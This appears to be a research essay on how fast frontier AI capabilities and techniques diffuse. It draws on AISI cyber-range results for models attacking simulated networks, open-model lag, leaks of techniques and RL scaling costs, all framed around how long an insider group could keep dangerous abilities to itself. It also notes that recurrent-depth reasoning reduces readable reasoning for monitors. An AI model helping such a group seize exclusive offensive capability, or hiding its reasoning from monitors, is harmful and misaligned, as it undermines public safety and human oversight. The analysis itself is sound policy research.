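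AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated network attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. The simulated network had no active defenders, and the test did not penalize the model for setting off alarms, so AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them.

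Anthropic was alone at this level for only weeks. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the same simulation in 2 of 10 attempts. On a separate set of expert-level hacking tasks, GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4% and Mythos Preview 68.6%, a difference within the margin of error. Ten attempts are also too few to distinguish a 20% success rate from a 30% one, so neither test showed a clear difference between the models.

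OpenAI can't have done this by copying Mythos, because it must have been well into its work on GPT-5.5 before it could have seen what Mythos did. AISI dates both models' jumps in ability to April 2026, and a three-month training run begun on the day of Anthropic's announcement would have ended in July. The Decoder reports that AISI sees hacking ability as increasingly a by-product of general improvements in autonomy, reasoning and programming. If AISI is right, any lab that makes those improvements will get the hacking ability too, whether or not it has learned anything from Anthropic.

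Withholding Mythos therefore couldn't keep the ability exclusive, since OpenAI didn't need access to Mythos to match it. This is more worrying for an insider group than a leak, because a lab can investigate leaks and discipline those responsible, but it can't see which unannounced models its competitors have already trained.

The parity was brief. On May 13, AISI reported on a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, a version saved at a different point in its development. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, quotes the institute as saying that this checkpoint finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. The rise from 3 to 6 is weak evidence by itself. If two equally good models had nine successes between them, chance alone would give the newer one a lead at least this large nearly one time in five. The newer checkpoint also passed "Cooling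 Tower", a simulation of an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts. According to The Decoder, no model had done this before, including the earlier Mythos.

OpenAI had moved ahead by the time AISI compared models again in July. Its GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result on The Last Ones, followed by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

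AISI had meanwhile built harder tests. The hardest, Zero Energy, simulates a better-defended network with no deliberate weaknesses. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, while both Astra models succeeded in every run they completed. OpenAI had announced Sol in June and began releasing GPT-6 Astra about three months later, in September. AISI had expected no public model to pass in 2026, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*.

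Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several caveats, including that AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, that no security staff were watching the network, and that a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. AISI also hasn't tested other labs' models on Zero Energy, so Anthropic or Google may have had an equally capable model at the time. The typical successful run of GPT-6.2 Astra cost \$168. At that price, the ability is scarce because access to the model without its safeguards is limited, though some people inside the lab have it.

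### How far behind the open models are

The release date of an open-weight model marks when its level of capability became available to everyone, since anyone can download it. Most developers of these models have fewer chips than the leading labs and hear less informal news about the leaders' work, so they probably lag further behind than a peer lab would, though training on the leaders' outputs may shorten the delay.

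In July 2026 AISI published its first analysis of this lag in hacking ability. The best open-weight model it tested was GLM-5.2, which Zhipu AI had released in June. On 70 separate tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. On the simulated networks it only matched Claude Opus 4.5, released the previous November. DeepSeek V4-Pro, the other prominent open model tested, equalled Opus 4.5 on the separate tasks but did worse on the networks than Claude Sonnet 4.5. The Decoder explains that AISI puts less weight on the network result because it rests on fewer scenarios, and because a model may fail there by losing track of a long plan rather than by lacking hacking skill. AISI also didn't tune the open models for the tests, so it may have slightly underrated them. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, likewise judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight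 model for hacking at its release, but that it was significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models.

Others have measured the lag in different ways. Epoch AI compares models on a general index that combines many tests, while Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, uses an index for hacking alone. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, compared the length of the tasks models can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer called the report partly advocacy. Mozilla's estimate is still close to Epoch AI's.

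| Measured by | Ability | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | Separate hacking tasks | About 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Simulated network attacks | About 7 months |
| Barry, for the newer GLM-5.3 | Hacking index | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General index, average since January | 4 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of task | About 4.4 months |
| Raschka, on the day of release | General index, five large models from 2024 to 2026 | 64 to 175 days |

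The lag shows no clear trend. AISI found that it had narrowed from 6 to 10 months for earlier open models, but Barry's figure for a newer model is at the long end of AISI's new range. An earlier edition of Epoch AI's general comparison put the lag at three months, so by that measure open models had fallen slightly further behind.

Moonshot, another Chinese developer, released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 reached the same score. This is the shortest lag, and it is too short to be the time Moonshot took to copy Fable 5.1. A three-month training run would have had to start before Fable 5.1 came out. Post-training an existing model can take less time, so Moonshot might still have learned something from Fable 5.1, but most of the work must already have been under way, as it was with GPT-5.5.

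These figures also depend on the date of measurement. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on the day its weights came out, and 93 days behind on December 3, because another 29 days had passed without a better open model. By then Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was well ahead, with a score of 368 to Kimi's 337. With a steady four-month lag, an insider group can keep its general lead as long as it keeps improving, but any particular ability it needs to keep to itself will be on the internet in four to seven months.

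Not everyone who downloads a model can run it. According to Tom's Hardware, Kimi K3's files take up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's recommended setup uses at least 64 AI chips. A company or a government can afford that easily enough. Diario TI reports that Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to reach the ability that the Astra models showed on Zero Energy during 2027. That would be 4 to 16 months after GPT-6 Astra's release.

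### How techniques get out

A lab can keep a finished model behind a login page, but employees who know the ideas behind it change jobs and talk to people outside the lab. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, published by RAND, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked 20 experts in AI and security how an outsider might get hold of a lab's techniques, and listed 44 methods of attack. The experts worried most about people, including employees who accidentally give something away in conversation or in a conference talk. They thought that even an amateur with \$1,000 and a few days could exploit former employees, exposed passwords or badly configured systems.

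Techniques are also harder to guard than weights because some of the most valuable ones can be described briefly. Stealing weights means moving an enormous file, while the Transformer's attention mechanism could have leaked through an overheard phone call. A large training system with tens of thousands of lines of code is harder to steal. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how valuable a technique is and how hard it is to steal, so a lab can't assume that its best secrets are the safest.

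Published papers are still an important way for techniques to spread, even though the leading labs have become secretive. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued the pretraining innovations used in two open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Of the 17 he found in DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek had invented five, and the other 12 came from elsewhere. The true share of borrowed ideas may be higher, since developers are more likely to cite their own work.

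Barnett's main question was how much compute it takes to discover such things. For each of the 36 innovations in his list, he added up the compute used in the training runs described in the paper that introduced it. About half would have been possible with no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019, and about half with eight Nvidia H100 chips. A quarter needed almost no computation, mostly because they were faster ways of doing the same arithmetic, though testing some of them required many chips for a short time. The experiments in the original Transformer paper used about $4 \times 10^{19}$ operations. Epoch AI estimates that training DeepSeek-R1 took 100,000 times as many.

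A peer lab therefore has far more compute than it needs to discover the same idea. For innovations that needed significant computation, Barnett's figures are rising by about 2.5 times a year. If that continues, the median innovation in this group will need around $10^{24}$ operations in 2028, and the median innovation overall will need hardware equal to about 1,000 H100s. That would exclude most universities but none of the frontier labs.

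AI labs spend most of their compute on experiments, which seems odd if discoveries take as little compute as Barnett found. The likely explanation is that he could count only what the papers reported. He had no figures for the failed experiments behind each success, and often none for the later, larger runs that showed an idea still worked at scale. He also left out proprietary techniques and all of post-training. So an idea that works may take little compute to test but a lot to find among all the ideas that don't. A rival that hears which idea to try can skip the leader's failed experiments, which is why a short conversation can be so valuable.

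Brass-Gershovich and colleagues nevertheless think labs can protect their techniques to a useful degree. They adapt RAND's five security levels for protecting weights to cover techniques. Basic measures, such as encrypting laptops and sharing sensitive research only with the teams that need it, cost little, and many labs may have them already. The middle level is meant to stop organised criminals and disloyal employees, and adds formal secrecy compartments, screening of new staff and software that monitors for unusual behaviour. To resist the most capable states, a lab would need isolated buildings, government-style vetting and travel restrictions, and might have to house researchers on site.

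The experts disagreed about whether the strictest measures would be worth the damage to research. Their assessment of what attackers could do was opinion, and nobody in the study measured how often techniques leak. But if the assessment is right, leaks happen partly because labs choose not to do more to prevent them, and a lab that became frightened enough could slow them.

Tighter security might help or hinder an insider group. Compartments reduce the number of people who know a complete recipe, and senior people would probably still be among them. But the highest levels of security aim to prevent any single insider from obtaining all of the lab's important techniques, so a small group that wanted them all would have to break the lab's rules. Rivals could also discover the techniques independently, which no amount of security prevents.

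### What release dates leave out

Nearly all of these lags are measured from the day a company released a model. An insider group's advantage starts when the lab first has the technique or the model, which may be much earlier. OpenAI had an early version of its reasoning technique by November 2023, 14 months before R1 appeared. Measured from that date, DeepSeek's lag was more than three times Raschka's 130 days. Fourteen months probably overstates the lag, because the early version was not o1. But the people who knew about it knew where the field was going ten months before everyone else.

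Raschka warns that labs may have reached his scores earlier with private models, and the problem is getting worse. Mathur (2026), in *AI’s familiar chorus, 2048-bit RSA and agentic shopping isn’t for everyone*, reports that Anthropic says it has paused the general release of new frontier models. He is somewhat sceptical of the companies' claims about slowing down.

Some discoveries have no release date. According to the Associated Press article *Tech Companies Back U.S. Call to Upgrade Encryption Systems* (2026), the US National Security Agency said in December 2026 that leading AI companies had disclosed recent discoveries affecting the security of some encryption systems in use. The public heard about these discoveries because the companies chose to tell the government, but a group that wanted to read other people's messages would have had a strong reason to keep them secret.

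The sample is also biased because it includes only techniques that outsiders learned about. OpenAI sold a reasoning model, so outsiders know that rivals copied it. Suppose a lab has ten secret techniques, of which two get out within months and eight never do. Outsiders would see only the two short-lived secrets and might conclude that secrets never last. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues similarly distinguish techniques that outsiders can spot in a product, such as reasoning, from subtle training tricks that leave no trace. They think some techniques give an advantage for only weeks and others might do so for years.

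It is hard to find a named AI technique that one lab has kept to itself for years. The missing part of AlphaFold 2 stayed exclusive for at least seven months, until DeepMind released it. The first clue to a technique can get out quickly. Rediff's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Launch Advanced AI; Astra Sparks Monitoring Concerns* (2026) describes reports, published around the launch of GPT-6 Astra, that the model used "recurrent depth", a technique that moves some of a model's reasoning out of readable text and into its internal calculations. Competitors then had a name and a rough description, though they may still have needed a long time to get the technique working. OpenAI's steep and largely unexplained improvement in pretraining during 2026 is a more promising candidate for a lasting secret, but nobody outside the company can say how much of it came from techniques that other labs lack.

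OpenAI overtook Anthropic for the best result on The Last Ones between May and July. This is indirect evidence against either company having a big, lasting secret for making models far better at hacking. If one had such a technique, and the other could neither copy it nor find a substitute, the same company should have stayed in front. But a few months is a short time, and both companies were also adding compute. Smaller secrets could easily have survived unnoticed.

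## What it costs to use a post-training recipe once it is known

A rival that learns a post-training recipe still has to pay for the training. In early 2025 that training seemed cheap enough for almost anyone to do, which would have meant that only secrecy protected a good recipe. Developers have since put far more compute into reinforcement learning, so a rival now needs far more compute to get the same results.

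### Why post-training looked cheap

DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model related to R1, is the best-known example of inexpensive post-training. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) puts the model's reinforcement learning at 100,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one AI chip working for one hour). *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes that Chinese developers paid between \$1.50 and \$3 per GPU-hour for the same type of chip, which would make the cost \$150,000 to \$300,000. ProRL, a project from May 2025, used only 16,000 GPU-hours, which would cost \$24,000 to \$48,000 at the same prices, to train a model with 1.5 billion weights that rivalled larger models on some tests.

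These figures leave out the cost of pretraining the base model. R1-Zero's reinforcement learning used 3.75% as much compute as its pretraining, so the pretraining must have taken about 2.7 million GPU-hours. A small team that starts from an open-weight model avoids this cost because another company has already done the pretraining.

The base model also supplies much of the ability. In OpenAI's essay on perplexity, Pachocki writes that GPT-4 could already make good use of written-out reasoning, which prompted the company to develop reasoning models. On this view, reinforcement learning mostly brings out and strengthens abilities the model gained in pretraining. This account is incomplete, since ProRL reports that long training produced ways of solving problems that the base model did not have.

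The same recipe does more for a better base model. The software company Cursor trains a series of coding models called Composer, and Rush's *A technical report on Composer 2* reports that lowering the base model's prediction error improved the results of later reinforcement learning. Khatri and colleagues applied one recipe to a model with 8 billion weights and to Llama 4 Scout, a much larger model from Meta. Scout surpassed the smaller model's performance using a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. So a rival with a weak base model would get less out of a stolen recipe than the lab that developed it, unless the rival could download a better base model. This limit would not apply to a peer lab, which has a strong base model of its own.

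### The S-shaped curve

Labs have had formulas for predicting the results of pretraining since about 2020, but they had nothing comparable for reinforcement learning. Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to look for such a formula. In each step of their basic setup, an 8-billion-weight model made 16 attempts at each of 48 mathematics problems. They typically used 80 chips, 64 of them only to generate attempts. Every 100 steps, they tested the model on 1,000 problems held back from training and recorded its pass rate, the share of attempts that were correct.

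The pass rate followed an S-shaped curve:

$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here $R_C$ is the pass rate after $C$ GPU-hours and $R_0$ is the pass rate at the start. $A$ is the ceiling, which the pass rate approaches but never exceeds. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the midpoint, the compute needed for half of the possible improvement. $B$ is the steepness, and a higher value means the improvement happens over a narrower range of compute.

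A hypothetical recipe has a starting pass rate of 0.20, a ceiling of 0.60, a midpoint of 10,000 GPU-hours and a steepness of 1. At 10,000 GPU-hours, the denominator is 2, so the model has made half of the possible 0.40 gain and its pass rate has risen to 0.40. At 100,000 GPU-hours, the denominator is 1.1 and the pass rate is about 0.56. The table compares this recipe with a hypothetical alternative that has the same starting pass rate and steepness, but a ceiling of 0.50 and a midpoint of 2,000 GPU-hours.

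| GPU-hours | Ceiling 0.60, midpoint 10,000 | Ceiling 0.50, midpoint 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| 10,000 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| 100,000 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

(The top row is only illustrative. Khatri and colleagues usually fit their curves from about 1,500 GPU-hours onwards, because the pass rate behaves differently in early training.)

Suppose the leader uses the recipe in the middle column with 100,000 GPU-hours, and a rival knows every detail of the recipe but has only 10,000. The leader scores 0.56 and the rival 0.40, and the rival can't close that gap by learning more about the recipe. If the leader had 1,000,000 GPU-hours and the rival 100,000, the scores would be 0.60 and 0.56. A tenfold difference in compute therefore matters much less near the top of the curve than in the middle.

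Disclosure also helps the rival choose a recipe. A lab that tested both recipes at 10,000 GPU-hours would choose the one on the right, which is the worse of the two at 100,000. Khatri and colleagues found that some real methods that looked better with little compute did worse with more. A rival that knows which recipe the leader settled on can avoid this mistake without paying for the large runs that would expose it.

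### What moves the ceiling

Khatri and colleagues began with a standard method and changed one part at a time. Changing the loss function, the formula that converts the checker's marks into adjustments to the weights, raised the ceiling. More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer also raised it, from 0.52 to 0.61. Precision matters because the software that generates attempts and the software that updates the weights compute slightly different probabilities for the same token, and these errors disturb training.

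Using larger batches of problems and letting the model write longer attempts also raised it. Both changes slowed progress at first, so a lab with little compute might wrongly reject them.

Other choices mainly affected how quickly the model approached the ceiling. For example, the model reached about the same ceiling with less compute when the chips generating attempts kept working while other chips updated the weights. The way the software averaged and rescaled the marks had a similar effect, as did the choice of which problems to repeat.

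The precision fix resembles the valuable few-line secrets that Amodei worried about, because it is a small change with a large effect and anyone who hears about it can use it. But MiniMax had already published it, so there was nothing to steal. Khatri and colleagues assembled their whole recipe, ScaleRL, from existing methods, and in their tests it beat the published recipes of DeepSeek, MiniMax and two other developers. Careful testing of public ideas could therefore be enough to give a lab a better recipe than several of its competitors had published.

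A rival might not need every detail, either. When Khatri and colleagues undid one choice at a time in the finished recipe, in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours, the ceiling barely moved and training mainly became less efficient. Even the precision fix made little difference to the 8-billion-weight model once the other improvements were in place, though it still helped Scout. Lacking several pieces at once could be more serious. Their starting method became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours because the software had to cut off too many attempts that exceeded the length limit.

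In their largest run, Khatri and colleagues trained the 8-billion-weight model for 100,000 GPU-hours. From a curve fitted to the first half of the run, they predicted a pass-rate ceiling of 0.645, and the rate leveled off near 0.65. In three smaller runs of the same recipe, the ceiling varied by no more than about 0.02. A rival could use this method to check whether it had copied a recipe correctly before paying for a full run.

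The study covers mostly mathematics, with some programming, on problems similar to those in training. It also used far less compute than the leading labs do. The 200,000 chips that xAI used to train Grok 4 provide 4.8 million GPU-hours in a day, 48 times as many as the study's largest run used. Nobody outside the labs knows whether the curve keeps its shape at that scale, or on long tasks such as breaking into a network.

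### How much developers now spend

Reinforcement learning compute later rose above a few percent of pretraining compute. Khatri and colleagues note that OpenAI used more than ten times as much compute for reinforcement learning in o3 as in o1, and that xAI made a similar increase from Grok 3 to Grok 4. A chart xAI showed at Grok 4's launch in July 2025 suggested that the model's reinforcement learning had used about as much compute as its pretraining.

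Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) reports that the company scaled up reinforcement learning 20-fold on the same pretrained model it had used for Composer 1, and that post-training used more compute than pretraining that model had. Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, starts from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot. *Introducing Composer 2.5* attributes 85% of Composer 2.5's total compute to "additional training and RL". If the other 15% is Moonshot's pretraining, Cursor used between five and six times as much compute as Moonshot. The 85% probably includes further pretraining on code, as Cursor's additional training did for Composer 2, so reinforcement learning alone would account for less.

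On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests work at a computer's command line, Cursor reports 69.3% for Composer 2.5, compared with 69.4% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and 82.7% for GPT-5.5. A company can apparently come close to a frontier lab in one specialty with a free base model, good techniques and enough compute for post-training. But Cursor then started training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, using ten times as much total compute. It evidently didn't think that better post-training of someone else's model would improve its results enough.

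The largest labs don't publish how they split compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning. Toby Ord of the University of Oxford guessed in October 2025 that reinforcement learning at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not quite caught up with pretraining but was probably close. *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026) reports that reinforcement learning was involved in more than half of Scale AI's training work in February 2026, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier. Scale AI supplies training data to Google DeepMind and Meta, so its figures show what labs were buying from one supplier but not how they used their chips.

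Pretraining's share of training compute may since have risen. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a post for the AI-testing organisation METR, calculate that the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. If OpenAI achieved the faster fall partly with bigger pretraining runs, reinforcement learning's share of compute could have shrunk even while the amount it used grew.

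The higher spending changes who can use a leaked recipe. If DeepSeek had put as much compute into R1-Zero's reinforcement learning as into its pretraining, it would have needed about 2.7 million GPU-hours, or \$4 million to \$8 million at Denain and Wu's prices. Few university groups could pay that for one run, but any peer lab and many start-ups could. The cost would be higher for today's frontier models, which are much larger than DeepSeek's was.

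### What the extra compute buys

Ord, in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, argues that this spending brings poor returns. He uses two charts that OpenAI published with o1, showing its scores on AIME, an American school mathematics competition. Letting the model reason for 100 times as long raised its score from about 20% to 80%. Using 100 times as much compute for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. That is roughly half the improvement, so Ord estimates that going from 20% to 80% by training alone would take 10,000 times as much compute. A later chart for o3 fits this fairly well, with a gain from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in training compute.

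Labs could afford such increases because they initially spent very little on reinforcement learning. Ord estimates that early reasoning models cost only about 1% more to train than their base models. A tenfold increase in that extra spending raises the total cost of training from 1.01 to 1.1 times the cost of pretraining. A second tenfold increase raises it to 2 times, which is still manageable. A third raises it to 11 times, which is 5.5 times the previous total, and after that each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning raises the total almost tenfold.

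Ord also estimated what it would take to match a jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, which required about 100 times more pretraining. He cites estimates that a lab would need 1,000 times more inference. By his rule that reinforcement learning needs twice as many factors of ten as inference, he calculates that it would need 1,000,000 times more reinforcement learning. This number is much shakier than the 10,000, because it depends on two rough conversions.

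Epoch AI's reply, *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), questions even the 10,000 figure. It points out that OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axes of the o1 charts, and that Ord had only a few points to estimate the slopes from. OpenAI also had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient while it was such a small part of the cost. Better methods can improve the returns a good deal. In the study by Khatri and colleagues, the pass rate rose more than twice as steeply with ScaleRL as with DeepSeek's GRPO, although at much lower compute than o1 or o3 used.

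Readers raised other objections under a forum copy of the essay, *How well does RL scale*. One suggested that some of the inefficiency comes from attempts getting longer. During R1's training, they grew from about 500 tokens to about 9,000. Ord calculated that if the length increases steadily with each step, 100 times the compute allows only 10 times as many steps, which could explain a good part of the poor scaling. The same reader expected returns to improve as labs spent more on data, because adding compute had been cheaper early on than writing new problems. The reader still thought reinforcement learning scaled worse than pretraining, but not as badly as Ord claimed.

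Another reader argued that Ord was comparing the wrong things, because extra thinking time improves a model only up to a point and reinforcement learning raises that point. The reader said that GPT-5 is much better than GPT-4 when both use a huge amount of inference. Ord mostly accepted this. His main claim was that the benefit of reinforcement learning comes largely from letting a model make use of longer reasoning, so a developer pays once for the training and again every time someone uses the model.

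This disagreement affects whether a rival can make up for an insider group's extra training by spending more on each answer. On Ord's figures, ten times more reinforcement learning improves a model about as much as letting it reason for three times as long. A rival with a tenth of the leader's training compute could therefore catch up by paying three times as much per answer, which is a small expense if it needs only a few important answers. But this wouldn't work if the extra training lets the leader's model do tasks that the weaker model can't do however long it reasons. Epoch AI thinks reinforcement learning does unlock some new tasks, particularly long ones. The dangerous abilities that an insider group would want, such as hacking a well-defended network, involve long tasks, so the rival shouldn't count on longer reasoning to replace the missing training.

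A rival that has used the recipe to train a model also needs chips to run it. In one of Ord's examples, the reasoning model wrote about 30 times as much as its base model to get its best scores. Epoch AI expects this burden to shrink quickly, because the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability falls by very roughly 5 to 10 times a year. Its example is a task that costs \$50,000 when an AI can first do it. At the faster rate, that task would cost \$5,000 a year later and \$500 the year after. High running costs might therefore keep an ability from most people for a year or two, but they wouldn't stop a peer lab from using it.

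### Environments, data and users

Someone also has to build the environments the model practises in. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* describes how a developer might teach a model to make slides. A supplier builds a working copy of PowerPoint, then pays consultants and designers to write the marking scheme. The developer needs different environments for spreadsheets, websites and every other kind of work it wants the model to do.

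Developers often can't use real software to train models. *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* explains that a developer can give a thousand copies of a model the same programming problem, each with its own copy of the code, but can't send them all to try the same checkout page on Amazon, because Amazon would block them. The developer has to build a replica of the site, which currently takes a lot of human labour.

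But a rival can buy much of this work. ChinaTalk found at least nine American companies that do it for Chinese labs, and estimates that American data suppliers sell those labs roughly half a billion dollars' worth of products and services. Only part of that spending is on environments. Environments are a weak basis for a lasting advantage when suppliers trade in them, because a supplier that has learned to build something for one lab can sell something similar to another. AI is also taking over some of the labour. Cursor uses earlier versions of Composer to set up new programming environments and check that they run.

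User feedback is harder to buy. Cursor also trains Composer on how people respond to it in real work, and sometimes releases an improved version several times a day. A competitor could read a full description of this system and still have no customers to learn from. An insider group with a secret model would have the same problem, since it couldn't let the public use the model without revealing it. The group could still use data from its lab's released products, but that data would come from people using a weaker model.

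### What copying saves on experiments

Most obviously, a leaked recipe saves its user the cost of finding it. Denain and Wu estimated what share of three companies' research and development compute spending went to final training runs, the ones that produce released models. They used accounts that MiniMax and Zhipu AI (also known as Z.ai) published before selling shares, and an earlier estimate for OpenAI.

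| Company | Period | R&D compute spending | Final runs | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | \$5 billion | 9.6% | \$4.5 billion |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | \$141 million | 22.6% | \$109 million |
| Zhipu AI | July 2024 to June 2025 | \$216 million | 12.3% | \$189 million |

A rival that needed only the final training runs could do what OpenAI did in 2024 for about a tenth of the compute budget. The real saving must be smaller, because the rest of the budget includes generating training data, some of which the rival would still need, as well as failed experiments and training models that are never released. The rival would also have to adapt the recipe to its own base model and chips. The figures cover both pretraining and post-training, so they don't show how much a post-training recipe alone would save.

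The two Chinese companies provide a rough test because both were behind the frontier and could learn from the leaders. They should therefore have needed fewer experiments and spent a larger share on final runs. MiniMax did, but Zhipu AI's share was close to OpenAI's. Even MiniMax's result depends heavily on Hailuo 02, a video model that could have cost between \$5 million and \$51 million to train. Excluding the Hailuo models lowers MiniMax's share to about 12%, but that figure is too low because Denain and Wu couldn't also exclude the experiments behind them. They consider the evidence inconclusive.

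This evidence also comes from companies copying from the outside. MiniMax and Zhipu AI worked from papers, rumours and the leaders' products, and as far as anyone knows they didn't have a complete recipe from OpenAI. A rival that obtained the leader's code and records of failed experiments could save much more than they did. The ScaleRL study is a small example. Its largest run took less than a quarter of the project's total GPU-hours, and anyone can now use the recipe without repeating the rest.

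The table below sorts the parts of post-training by what a rival would still have to pay after learning the recipe.

| Part of post-training | Cost to copy | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Loss function, numerical precision and similar settings | Cheap | A short description is enough, and the finished recipe tolerates some mistakes |
| A small fine-tuning or reinforcement learning run | Cheap | It takes thousands of dollars' worth of compute if a strong base model is free |
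| Knowing which ideas failed | Cheap | The leader has already paid for the experiments, but the rival needs its records |
| A full-size reinforcement learning run | Costly | The compute can equal or exceed that of pretraining |
| A strong base model | Costly | Peer labs have one, and others depend on what they can download |
| Feedback from users | Costly | A rival needs a popular product of its own |
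| Training environments | Unclear | They take a lot of labour, but suppliers sell them and AI can build some of them |
| Long reasoning at the time of use | Unclear | It is expensive at first, but the cost of a given ability falls quickly |
| Making the recipe work on a different base model | Unclear | Zhipu AI still spent heavily on experiments, but it may not have had a full recipe |

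## How much of a compute gap remains when techniques are shared

A rival that knows all of the leader's methods but has only a hundredth as many chips is still 100 times behind in compute. Scale-dependent techniques such as the Transformer can make that gap matter more, because the rival gains less from them than the leader does.

### The Transformer and the LSTM

Before the Transformer, many language models used a design called the LSTM (long short-term memory), which reads a text one token at a time and updates a running summary. A Transformer processes all the tokens at once. For *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, researchers at MIT trained small models of both kinds, with 1.6 million to 29 million weights, and recorded the lowest prediction error that each design reached at each level of compute. For both, the error followed a curve of this form:

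$$L - 1.9 = A \times C^{-\alpha}$$

$L$ is the prediction error and $C$ is the training compute. The 1.9 is an estimate of the error that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. $A$ sets the height of the curve, and $\alpha$ sets how quickly the removable error shrinks as compute grows. The researchers measured an $\alpha$ of 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the Transformer. Ten times more compute therefore cuts the LSTM's removable error by about 14% and the Transformer's by about 19%.

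This seemingly small difference means that the Transformer's compute-equivalent gain keeps growing as compute increases. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a fairly high error, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extending the curves to the amounts of compute developers used in 2017, when the Transformer came out, gives a gain of about 77x.

Most later improvements don't work this way. The researchers also built a "retro" Transformer without four standard refinements from after 2017, and its $\alpha$ was 0.089, close to the modern version's. Those refinements save about the same proportion of compute in a large run as in a small one.

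The paper identifies one other change that favoured big runs. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI published a rule for dividing compute between a bigger model and more training text. A 2022 correction, known as Chinchilla, put more of the compute into text. According to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, the two rules are about equally good at $10^{20}$ operations, but the newer one gives a gain of 10x or more at frontier scale. The Chinchilla rule is simple enough for anyone to memorize, but it would do almost nothing for a lab with small training runs.

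### A hundredfold gap before and after disclosure

Forethought gives slightly different figures for the Transformer, apparently from an earlier version of the MIT paper. The gain was about 6x at $10^{15}$ operations and 28x at $10^{17}$. Suppose a leader trains with $10^{17}$ operations and a rival with $10^{15}$, and at first only the leader knows about Transformers. Measured by the compute an LSTM would need to match each model, the leader is 100 × 28, or 2,800x, ahead. Disclosure reduces the lead to about 470x, because the rival gains only 6x at its scale. If the rival also gained 28x, the lead would fall to 100x.

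This calculation is slightly off because it treats $10^{15}$ and $10^{17}$ as the compute the two labs actually use, whereas *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* defines the gain at the compute the old method would use. A gain of 28x at $10^{17}$ means that an LSTM trained with $10^{17}$ operations only matches a Transformer trained with $10^{17}/28$. With the curves in the paper's current version, the LSTM compute needed to match a Transformer grows as the Transformer's compute to the power 0.093/0.067, or about 1.39. A 100x compute gap between two labs that both use Transformers is therefore equivalent to a gap of $100^{1.39}$, or about 600x, between two labs that both use LSTMs.

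Now that both labs use Transformers, the rival needs 100 times as many chips to catch up, rather than 600 times. On the fitted curves, the leader's removable error is 42% lower than the rival's while the Transformer is secret and 35% lower once both labs use it. It would be 27% lower if neither lab had ever discovered the Transformer. Disclosure therefore removes only about half of what the secret added to the leader's advantage.

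Scale-dependence hardly matters between labs of similar size, since a 1.5x lead in chips is equivalent to about 1.8x in LSTM terms. Scale-dependence would matter more to an insider group that could use only a tenth of its own lab's chips. Once a peer lab had the technique and used all of its chips, the group's tenfold deficit would be equivalent to about 24x in the same terms.

### How much progress depends on scale

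Forethought reports that, on the paper's earlier figures, techniques improved efficiency by 21,400x between 2017 and 2025 for developers whose compute kept growing, doubling it about every 7 months. For a developer whose compute stayed at $10^{18}$ operations, the same techniques improved efficiency by only 155x, doubling it about every 13 months.

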